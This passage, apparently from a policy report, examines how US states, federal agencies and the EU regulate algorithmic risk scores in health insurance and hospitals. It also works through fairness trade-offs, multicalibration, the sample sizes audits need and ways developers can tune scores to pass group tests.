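In 2024 Colorado also passed a general law on "high-risk" AI. It included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and a duty to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The law never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, two months before it was due to start (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and on May 14 the governor signed a replacement without either duty.

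The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is mainly about notice. A company that uses an automated score to make an important decision must tell the person, explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at the evidence and not simply defer to the score. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors could also overrule a score, but they barely changed who got help. People can correct wrong data about themselves but have no right to correct the score. The law does not require companies to compare groups.

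Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post.

Insurers and hospitals avoid most of the new general law's requirements. An insurer subject to the 2021 law automatically complies with the new one in its insurance business, but the 2021 law still has no test. Hospitals, health plans and others covered by federal health privacy law are exempt from nearly all of the new law's requirements, except for employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and explain automated decisions about financial assistance. Existing discrimination law still applies, and both the developer and the user of a score can be liable under it.

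A lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the Colorado law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the starting date as January 1, 2027. The attorney general has kept that date in draft rules but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw objects that the promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules come out.

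### Insurance regulators in other states

States do most of the insurance regulation in the US, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin is guidance on complying with existing law, not a model law or regulation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. About half the states had issued it by April 2026, according to the website Shadow AI Watch. The bulletin recommends testing for bias, but nearly a third of health insurers in an NAIC survey did not test regularly, the site also reports.

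The NAIC has since developed a set of questions that examiners can put to insurers. Twelve states agreed to try it out in a pilot that ran until September 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. The draft in the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) has four parts:

- how many AI models the insurer uses, and for what, including decisions on prior authorisation and level of care;
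- how it governs them;
- details of its high-risk systems;
- the data that go into them.

Examiners can use as many of the tool's parts as they like. The insurer decides which of its systems are high-risk, though an examiner may ask how it decided. State confidentiality rules protect the insurer's answers. The insurer must describe its testing, but the first two parts don't require a particular statistic or set a pass mark. The law firm Fenwick reports that the tool creates no new governance requirements.

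Fenwick also lists as unsettled whether the tool should cover generalised linear models, which include ordinary and logistic regression. Insurers have long used these models to set prices, and Medicare's payment formula is one of them. If the NAIC leaves them out, an insurer could avoid the tool's questions by using an older method. The NAIC planned to consider a revised tool for adoption in November 2026.

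New York's insurance regulator asks for more in its Circular Letter No. 7 (2024), which covers underwriting and pricing with AI or outside data. An insurer should first check whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class. If it does, the insurer should assess whether there is a legitimate and fair explanation. Even if there is, the insurer should look for another variable or method that serves the same purpose with less of an effect. The letter suggests several statistics, such as the ratio between two groups' approval rates, but lets the insurer choose the statistic and the threshold. The insurer keeps the records in case the regulator asks for them.

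The search for an alternative is the most useful step here. For the score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, the alternative was a different target variable. An insurer that only had to justify its existing model could have pointed out that it predicted cost accurately, without looking for another target.

### Patient care tools and the EU AI Act

The main US rule for hospitals is 45 CFR 92.210, which the health department issued in 2024 as part of the federal health care anti-discrimination regulations. It bars health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital, from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patients' care. Since May 1, 2025, these programmes have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use those traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination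 from each one. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulations' extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, but the duty still applies to the other traits.

The duty to look for risky tools depends on what goes into a score. The score Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race. A hospital might still have had to examine it because of other inputs, such as age, but it could have done so without comparing Black and White patients. The general ban covers a biased result whatever the inputs. The rule doesn't require a particular statistic, and a hospital doesn't have to report to anyone unless the health department investigates, usually after a complaint. A hospital that refuses to comply can ultimately lose federal funding. The rule doesn't cover a formula used only to pay insurers, because such a formula doesn't support decisions about care.

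The EU's AI Act (2024) treats AI systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. Developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also document the system's accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom it will be used. Insurers that use such a system must assess its effects on people's rights and notify the national authority. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not limit how much accuracy may differ between groups.

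These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until December 2027 at the latest, and EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026, as Goodwin notes. Goodwin lists the delay among the developments that led Colorado to rewrite its own law.

### Medicare drops its comparison of denials

CMS briefly had its own rule that would have made insurers publish results by group. Medicare Advantage insurers have committees that review their policies on utilisation management, including prior authorisation, the requirement to get the insurer's approval before treatment. According to APTA (2024), the physical therapists' association, a 2024 rule added a health equity expert to each committee, who had to approve a report on how prior authorisation affected members with social risk factors (low income and disability). The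 reports would have compared approval and denial rates, and insurers had to make them public.

The comparison was crude because insurers could combine all types of care. Suppose members with disabilities make 900 requests for routine services and 100 for nursing facilities, and the insurer refuses 2 percent of the routine requests and 40 percent of the nursing facility requests. Other members make 700 routine requests and 300 for nursing facilities, and the insurer refuses 2 percent and 15 percent. The overall denial rate is 5.8 percent for members with disabilities and 5.9 percent for other members, so the report would show no problem, even though the insurer refused nursing facility care to members with disabilities at more than twice the rate.

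CMS proposed to expand the analysis and add guardrails for AI in Medicare Advantage, but it adopted neither proposal in its April 2025 final rule, as the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Finalizes Technical Changes to Medicare Advantage and Prescription Drug Plans* reports. CMS then suspended enforcement of the existing analysis, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS Suspends New Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization Transparency Rules*. In November 2025, it proposed to abolish the analysis.

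CMS finalised the repeal in a rule published on April 6, 2026 and effective June 1, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026). The committees no longer need an equity expert, an annual analysis or a public report, as Becker's *CMS finalizes 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D rule* confirms. The same rule ended a requirement that insurers' quality programmes include work to reduce health disparities. It also cancelled a planned reward for plans that did well by members with social risk factors. The reward would have been part of the star ratings, which help determine insurers' bonuses.

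The stated reason was to reduce the burden on insurers, in line with Executive Order 14192 on deregulation. In its proposal, CMS listed the analysis among requirements that were "duplicative or no longer necessary or applicable". The analysis partly overlapped with a separate 2024 rule that requires insurers to publish their overall approval and denial rates, but those rates aren't broken down by group of members.

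### Sick people as a protected group

None of the eight rules lists a group defined by illness or cost. Three list disability, but one of those, the Medicare requirement, has been repealed. New York's letter and the EU Act rely on broader discrimination law, which also covers disability. Colorado's draft test omitted disability, although the 2021 law it was meant to implement includes it.

Colorado's 2021 law lets life insurers keep using medical information that has a direct relationship to mortality. They do not have to test it unless they use it in a model that also uses outside data. That is reasonable for life insurance, where charging sick people more is accepted practice.

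Health insurance law, by contrast, protects sick people, but it regulates what insurers do, not how their scores perform. A Medicare Advantage insurer may not deny or limit coverage because of a member's health, and CMS may not approve a plan whose benefits are likely to substantially discourage some eligible people from joining. The second rule bans the kind of plan design that underpayment encourages, but it doesn't require anyone to find out which patients insurers are underpaid for. CMS publishes predictive ratios by disease only for its own formula, and there is no penalty for a bad ratio.

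Disability law already gives some protection to many of the groups for which payment formulas are inaccurate, because federal regulations treat cancer, diabetes, major depression and schizophrenia as conditions that will almost always count as disabilities. But an auditor may test disabled people as a single group. Medicare's formula would pass that test by construction, because it has separate weights for people who qualified through disability, even if it badly underpaid for one of their illnesses.

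The EU AI Act's wording is the most open to interpretation. Developers must document a system's accuracy for "specific groups", which could include people with heart failure or a history of high spending if regulators read it that way. In the United States, a hospital whose score ranked patients with schizophrenia too low might be violating the federal ban on disability discrimination, but no rule would have required the hospital to measure that error.

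## The case for and against putting group measures first

A regulator could require hospitals and insurers to measure a score's errors for groups of patients and still judge the score mainly on something else. Rose and McGuire argue that for payments to health plans, fit for groups should take priority over fit for individuals. The main objections to group measures come from a debate about criminal justice, and some apply only partly to health care.

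### Why Rose and McGuire rank groups first

The argument for putting group measures first starts from the rule that insurers can't refuse individuals. An insurer that wants to avoid costly patients therefore has to deter a whole group, for example by paying psychiatrists so little that few join its network. The harm falls on people because they belong to that group. This part of the argument also applies to AI scores unrelated to payment. If a hospital's score is too low for patients with schizophrenia, many of them will miss out on extra care, even though the hospital has no wish to deter them.

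P-values are no better than R-squared at revealing such errors. In Rose and McGuire's data on 4 million people, all but three of the variables in the starting formula were statistically significant, including one for a severe pressure ulcer that only 109 people had. An analyst who chose variables by significance would have kept almost all of them and learned nothing about who was underpaid.

The last part of the argument is that net compensation, a group's gap in dollars, measures the insurer's incentive to serve that group well. In *Measuring efficiency of health plan payment systems*, Layton, Ellis and colleagues (2017) used economic models of insurer behaviour to develop measures that a regulator can calculate before any insurer has responded to a new formula. In an earlier working paper, *Deriving Risk Adjustment Payment Weights to Maximize Efficiency of Health Insurance Markets*, Layton,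 McGuire and van Kleef (2016) write that analysts usually first choose the weights that maximise a statistic such as R-squared, and only then evaluate the formula.

A gap in dollars reliably indicates an insurer's incentives only if the insurer can recognise the group and act on it. Zink and Rose (2021), in *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined by Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment*, add that the loss must be large enough to matter, which depends on the size of the group, the loss per member and whether the loss persists from year to year. The argument about incentives is also the part that applies least well to AI scores. A hospital that ranks patients doesn't gain or lose money according to each patient's residual, and a gap in predicted cost may be a poor measure of who needs care.

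Rose and McGuire want regulators to use a formal set of measures that balances overall fit with fit for several groups, rather than rely on a single group measure. One reason is that the formula that did best for mental illness in their exercise would have harmed kidney patients.

### Criteria that can't all be met

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The developer replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and White defendants who received it went on to reoffend. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that they follow from a difference in reoffending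 rates, which were 51 percent for Black defendants in the data and 39 percent for White defendants.

The same conflict can arise in a hospital. Suppose a score puts every patient's risk of an emergency hospital stay at either 10 or 60 percent, and the hospital offers extra help to those at 60 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a score of 60% | 200 | 600 |
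| Hospital stays among them | 120 | 360 |
| Patients with a score of 10% | 800 | 400 |
| Hospital stays among them | 80 | 40 |
| Average score, patients with a stay | 40% | 55% |
| Average score, patients without a stay | 15% | 30% |
| False-positive rate (share of patients without a stay whom the hospital helps) | 10% | 40% |
| False-negative rate (share of patients with a stay whom it misses) | 40% | 10% |

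The score is calibrated in both groups, since 60 percent of patients with a score of 60 percent have a stay, and 10 percent of those with a score of 10 percent do. But among patients with the same outcome, the average score differs between the two groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no better score could avoid this, short of a perfect one. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores for people who don't. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to its number of hospital stays. Let *y* be the average score of patients who have a stay and *x* the average score of those who don't. If *x* and *y* must be the same in both groups, then

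*800x + 200y = 200*

*600x + 400y = 400*

Dividing the first equation by 200 and the second by 400 gives 4x + y = 1 and 1.5x + y = 1. Both can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. If the groups had the same base rate, the two equations would be identical, so they would not conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

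Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no decisions. If *p* is the base rate and PPV is the share of selected patients who go on to have a stay, then

*false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − false-negative rate)*

The positive predictive value is 60 percent in both groups, but the odds of the outcome, p ÷ (1 − p), are 0.25 in group A and 0.67 in group B. If both groups also had the same false-negative rate, group B's false-positive rate would have to be 2.7 times group A's.

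A payment formula doesn't select anyone, so this second conflict arises only when someone applies a cut-off, for example to choose patients for a care programme or to deny coverage. The conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues describe also has a counterpart for spending. Suppose a calibrated forecast has an R-squared of 0.13 in each of two groups, whose average costs are $8,000 and $12,000. By the approximation used earlier for expensive patients, those who turned out to cost $30,000 had average predictions of about $10,900 in the cheaper group and $14,300 in the other. If a regulator required equal predictions for equally expensive patients, the forecast would have to be wrong for at least one group. But payment doesn't require equal predictions for them, because insurers attract or deter members before anyone knows what they will cost.

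Payment requires predicted and actual costs to match on average within each group. A forecast equal to each person's true expected cost would meet this requirement for all groups at once, so the requirements for different groups don't logically conflict. In practice, conflicts arise because formulas use few variables and budgets are fixed. Zink and Rose mention that regressions with many group constraints may have only degenerate solutions.

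*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that a developer can fit a score first, and a user, such as a hospital, can later adjust the cut-offs to meet whichever fairness rule it chooses. The adjustment uses one number per group and works even if the groups overlap.

### When equal error rates do harm

The hospital could equalise the false-positive rates in the example by helping only 150 of the 600 high-scoring patients in group B, chosen at random. The rate in group B would fall from 40 to 10 percent. But 450 patients with a 60 percent risk would lose their extra help, and 270 of them would end up in hospital.

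Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make this objection with the COMPAS data. They suppose that society will detain up to four people to prevent one violent crime, so judges should detain anyone with a risk above 25 percent. At that threshold, Black defendants have the higher false-positive rate, because more of them have high estimated risks. The least harmful way to equalise the rates is to use thresholds of 17 percent for White defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. (The 2018 text swaps these figures, but it also says that White defendants would face the stricter threshold, which fits the argument.) Judges would then detain some White defendants with risks below 25 percent and release some Black defendants with risks above it. If violent crime mostly affects people in the offender's own community, both groups would be worse off.

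Analysts can also equalise false-positive rates across groups by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel replaced the scores of some high-risk and low-risk Black defendants with their average, which moved many of them below the threshold. They enlarged this set until the false-positive rates were equal, by which point the AUROC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

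This is a strong case against using equal error rates as a target, but not against calibration or predictive ratios. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider calibration generally desirable, though insufficient. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give a medical example. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic disorders should predict accurately within both populations, and shouldn't lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalise false alarms.

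Different thresholds can still be right if a mistake does more harm to one group than to another. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and say decision-makers should weigh the harm directly. An auditor who finds unequal error rates should therefore ask what caused them before telling anyone to equalize them.

### Who chooses the groups

Zink and Rose warned that people who choose the groups may favour those with well-funded advocates, so in their 2021 study they had a computer search for underpaid groups. They fitted a payment formula, calculated everyone's residual, and trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict the residuals from age, sex and 12 chronic conditions. Each tree splits people into groups with similar residuals, such as older patients with both cancer and a mental illness. They kept the groups that appeared in at least 1 percent of the trees in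 each of three years.

The search found groups with several chronic conditions for whom the Marketplace formula underpaid by an estimated $10,000 to $29,600 per person. The formula underpaid by up to $12,000 for people with asthma, heart disease and a mental health or substance use disorder. That is more than the sum of the average underpayments for the three conditions, so an auditor who tested one disease at a time would have underestimated the problem.

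The same search found no group that Medicare's formula consistently underpaid or overpaid. This supports the formula, at least for those 12 conditions. It doesn't prove that every group is paid correctly, because the search targets the largest and most persistent gaps and can use only the attributes the analyst supplies. Using older Medicare data, Bergquist and colleagues did find underpayment for people with both mental and physical illnesses.

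### Calibration for millions of groups

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a more demanding standard called multicalibration. A developer specifies a large collection of groups, which may overlap. The score is multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every score v,

*| average outcome among members of S with score v − v | ≤ α*

where α is the permitted error. (The formal definition makes allowance for sets of people too small to measure.) The collection could include every group that four yes-or-no facts define, such as "over 80, female, diabetic and without a recent hospital stay". With 100 facts to choose from, there are almost 63 million such groups.

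The algorithm starts with any score and repeats two steps:

1. Find a group and a score at which the average outcome differs from the score by more than α.
2. Change the score of those people to match their average outcome.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 30 percent, but 42 percent of the 200 who are over 80 go to hospital. The algorithm raises the score of those 200 to 42 percent. They may now share a score with other patients, so it has to recheck groups that were previously correct. It stops when no gap larger than α remains.

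The algorithm eventually stops because each correction improves accuracy. Correcting a gap of g for a share q of patients lowers the mean squared error by q × g². For a yes-or-no outcome, the error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0. If every correction affects at least 1 percent of patients and closes a gap of at least 5 percentage points, the algorithm can make at most 40,000 corrections, assuming it uses the true averages.

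Multicalibration therefore needn't reduce overall accuracy, unlike the constrained payment formulas described earlier, because the algorithm can add as many corrections as it needs, while a constrained regression has a fixed set of variables. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) also notes that the gain may require a more complex model. To use multicalibration, CMS would probably have to give up a formula whose weights anyone can add up.

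The standard also takes a lot of data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) found that halving the error can require about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. The higher figure applies when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. A fixed list of groups requires only four times as much, but each added group can double the number of combinations to estimate, so ten overlapping groups can divide patients into 1,024 combinations.

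The more worrying result for a regulator is that, for some collections of groups, a developer can efficiently train a multicalibrated score but an outsider cannot efficiently estimate how far a given score falls short, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false (Okoroafor, 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*). A stricter standard, swap multicalibration, lets the auditor look for a different group at each score value. Okoroafor shows that an outsider can efficiently estimate the error on this standard, given a program that searches the collection for the worst-fitting group. A score that meets the stricter standard also meets the ordinary one. A regulator can still check a list of 50 groups one by one.

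Developers may not always need a special algorithm for group calibration. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary calibration methods sometimes gave better results across groups than setting aside part of the data for a separate correction.

Multicalibration makes it harder for well-organised groups to dominate an audit, because a computer generates the groups and nobody has to lobby for one. But someone still chooses the facts that define the groups. If records don't show who is homeless, none of the 63 million groups will be defined by homelessness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration doesn't address unfair data. If a developer used patients' costs to multicalibrate the score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the score would still rank patients by cost.

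### How many members a test needs

Medical spending varies so much that chance alone can produce large gaps in small groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs

*number of members = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ gap)²*

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance, and together they add up to 2.8. With an assumed standard deviation of $20,000, which is 40 times a gap of $500, detecting that gap takes (2.8 × 40)² members, or about 12,500.

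| Gap per member | Members needed |
|---:|---:|
| $250 | 50,176 |
| $500 | 12,544 |
| $1,000 | 3,136 |
| $2,000 | 784 |
| $5,000 | 125 |

(What matters is the variation in residuals, which is slightly less than the variation in spending. With an R-squared of 0.13, about 10,900 members would be enough to detect a $500 gap. The smallest figures in the table are too optimistic, because a few very large bills can dominate the average of a small group.)

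Testing many groups takes more data. An auditor who tests 100 groups that are all paid correctly should expect about five false alarms. To keep the risk of any false alarm at about 5 percent, the auditor has to use a stricter cut-off for each group, which raises the number of members needed to detect a $500 gap to about 30,000.

CMS can usually meet these requirements. It has data on 29 million people, so even a condition that affects one person in a thousand gives it 29,000 cases. A single insurer with 50,000 members has too few cases. If 1 percent of its members have a disease, it has 500 cases and can reliably detect only gaps of about $2,500 or more. A hospital auditing its own AI score has the same problem.

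Judging the score by overall accuracy would not solve this problem, because R-squared for the whole population is even less informative about those 500 people. Insurers could combine their data or several years of results, as Zink and Rose did when they required a group to appear in all three years. Their results were similar whether they set the minimum group size at 100 or 10,000. Auditors should also report the range of gaps that the data can't rule out, because a finding of "no significant gap" among 500 patients is consistent with a loss of more than $1,000 per patient.

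### Passing the test with a bad score

If a developer knows which groups an auditor will test, it can adjust the score for those groups and neglect the rest. The simplified Marketplace formula had a similar result, with payments that were correct for its four named groups but far too low for people with haemophilia.

Developers can also satisfy calibration by leaving out information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to deny loans to Black applicants, who tend to live in areas with high default rates, and so bases its score only on postal area. If Black and White applicants in the same area default equally often, the score is calibrated by race, but the bank can still turn down creditworthy Black applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that an inexperienced developer could produce the same result by accident.

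Suppose a hospital's care programme helps patients with a risk of 40 percent or more. In a poor neighbourhood, 500 patients have a risk of 10 percent and 500 have a risk of 50 percent. A score based on the neighbourhood alone gives all 1,000 the average, 30 percent. The score is perfectly calibrated for the neighbourhood, but none of the 500 high-risk patients gets help.

An auditor could detect the problem by testing smaller groups, such as people in the neighbourhood who have heart failure. It could also check individual accuracy, since a score that is the same for everyone in the neighbourhood explains none of the variation there. Keeping some test groups secret until the score is final would help too, but developers can't correct errors for groups they don't know about. A regulator could publish the attributes it will use to define groups but not the combinations.

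The risk that someone will tune a score to pass group measures is greater for AI scores than for Medicare's payment formula. CMS writes and tests the Medicare formula, so insurers can manipulate the diagnoses but can't adjust the weights. The developer of a commercial score controls the weights and may also choose which group results to report. Making R-squared the main test wouldn't remove the temptation to tune for the test, since reinsurance can raise R-squared without doing much to reduce selection incentives.

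### Other candidates for the main check

A regulator could instead prioritize checking the choice of target variable, individual accuracy or patient outcomes. The table shows whether each check would detect four of the failures described so far.

| Failure | Group measure of cost | Check of the target | Individual accuracy | Monitoring of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment formula omits frailty | Yes, if other records show who is frail | No | Hardly | Only if care suffers |
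| A care programme ranks patients by cost instead of need | No | Yes | No | Possibly, but late |
| A score gives everyone in a neighbourhood the average | Only with smaller groups | No | Yes | Possibly, but late |
| An insurer stops paying for nursing care on the average day | No | No | No | Yes |

Auditors have good reason to examine the target, the outcome a score predicts, before group measures, because every measure of error depends on it. In his lecture slides, *On Algorithms and Fairness*, Kleinberg asks whether an algorithm focuses on the right outcome before he asks about its inputs or its fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of arrests, which police may make at different rates for Black and White people who commit the same offence. A score can therefore predict arrests accurately but still exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose. Developers try to reduce this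 problem by predicting arrests for violent crimes, where they expect less bias, but often no record of the true outcome exists.

The main weakness of starting with the target is that its validity is partly a judgement about what the score is for, whereas an auditor can calculate a predictive ratio from data. To test the target, the auditor needs a second outcome that is closer to the real goal. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the target of the score they studied by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same scores. That comparison is itself a group measure, so checking the target and comparing groups partly overlap.

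Corbett-Davies and Goel make the best case for individual accuracy. They argue that developers should produce the most accurate estimates possible, using protected traits such as sex when these improve the prediction, and then apply the same threshold to everyone. In the COMPAS data, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so judges who treated equal scores equally would have been too harsh on women. Adding sex to the score would improve its accuracy and its calibration for women.

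Hébert-Johnson and colleagues observe that a score equal to everyone's true probability would be calibrated for every possible group. Developers who got close to that ideal might not need separate group tests. Medicare's formula is far from it, and a small improvement in accuracy can leave a large error for a group in place. Measuring individual accuracy is still useful as a second check because it can reveal problems within groups, as it would have with the old demographic formula.

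Monitoring patients comes closest to measuring harm. It covers failures that no test of the score can detect, such as the nursing-care cut-off in the table. But its results arrive only after patients have been affected, and it may not show whether the score, the staff or the insurer's policy was responsible. Rose and McGuire report that existing measures for ensuring equal access to mental health care are incomplete and "of doubtful effectiveness" for monitoring plans. Zink and Rose suggest that legal remedies, such as requiring adequate coverage for the conditions they identified, may sometimes work better than changing the payment formula.

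Monitoring also misses successful risk selection. If people with schizophrenia enrol elsewhere because a plan's psychiatric network is poor, the insurer has no records of their care, and its remaining members may be satisfied and healthy. To detect the selection, a regulator would have to compare the plan's members with people outside it, or look at the payment gap that gave the insurer a reason to deter people with schizophrenia.
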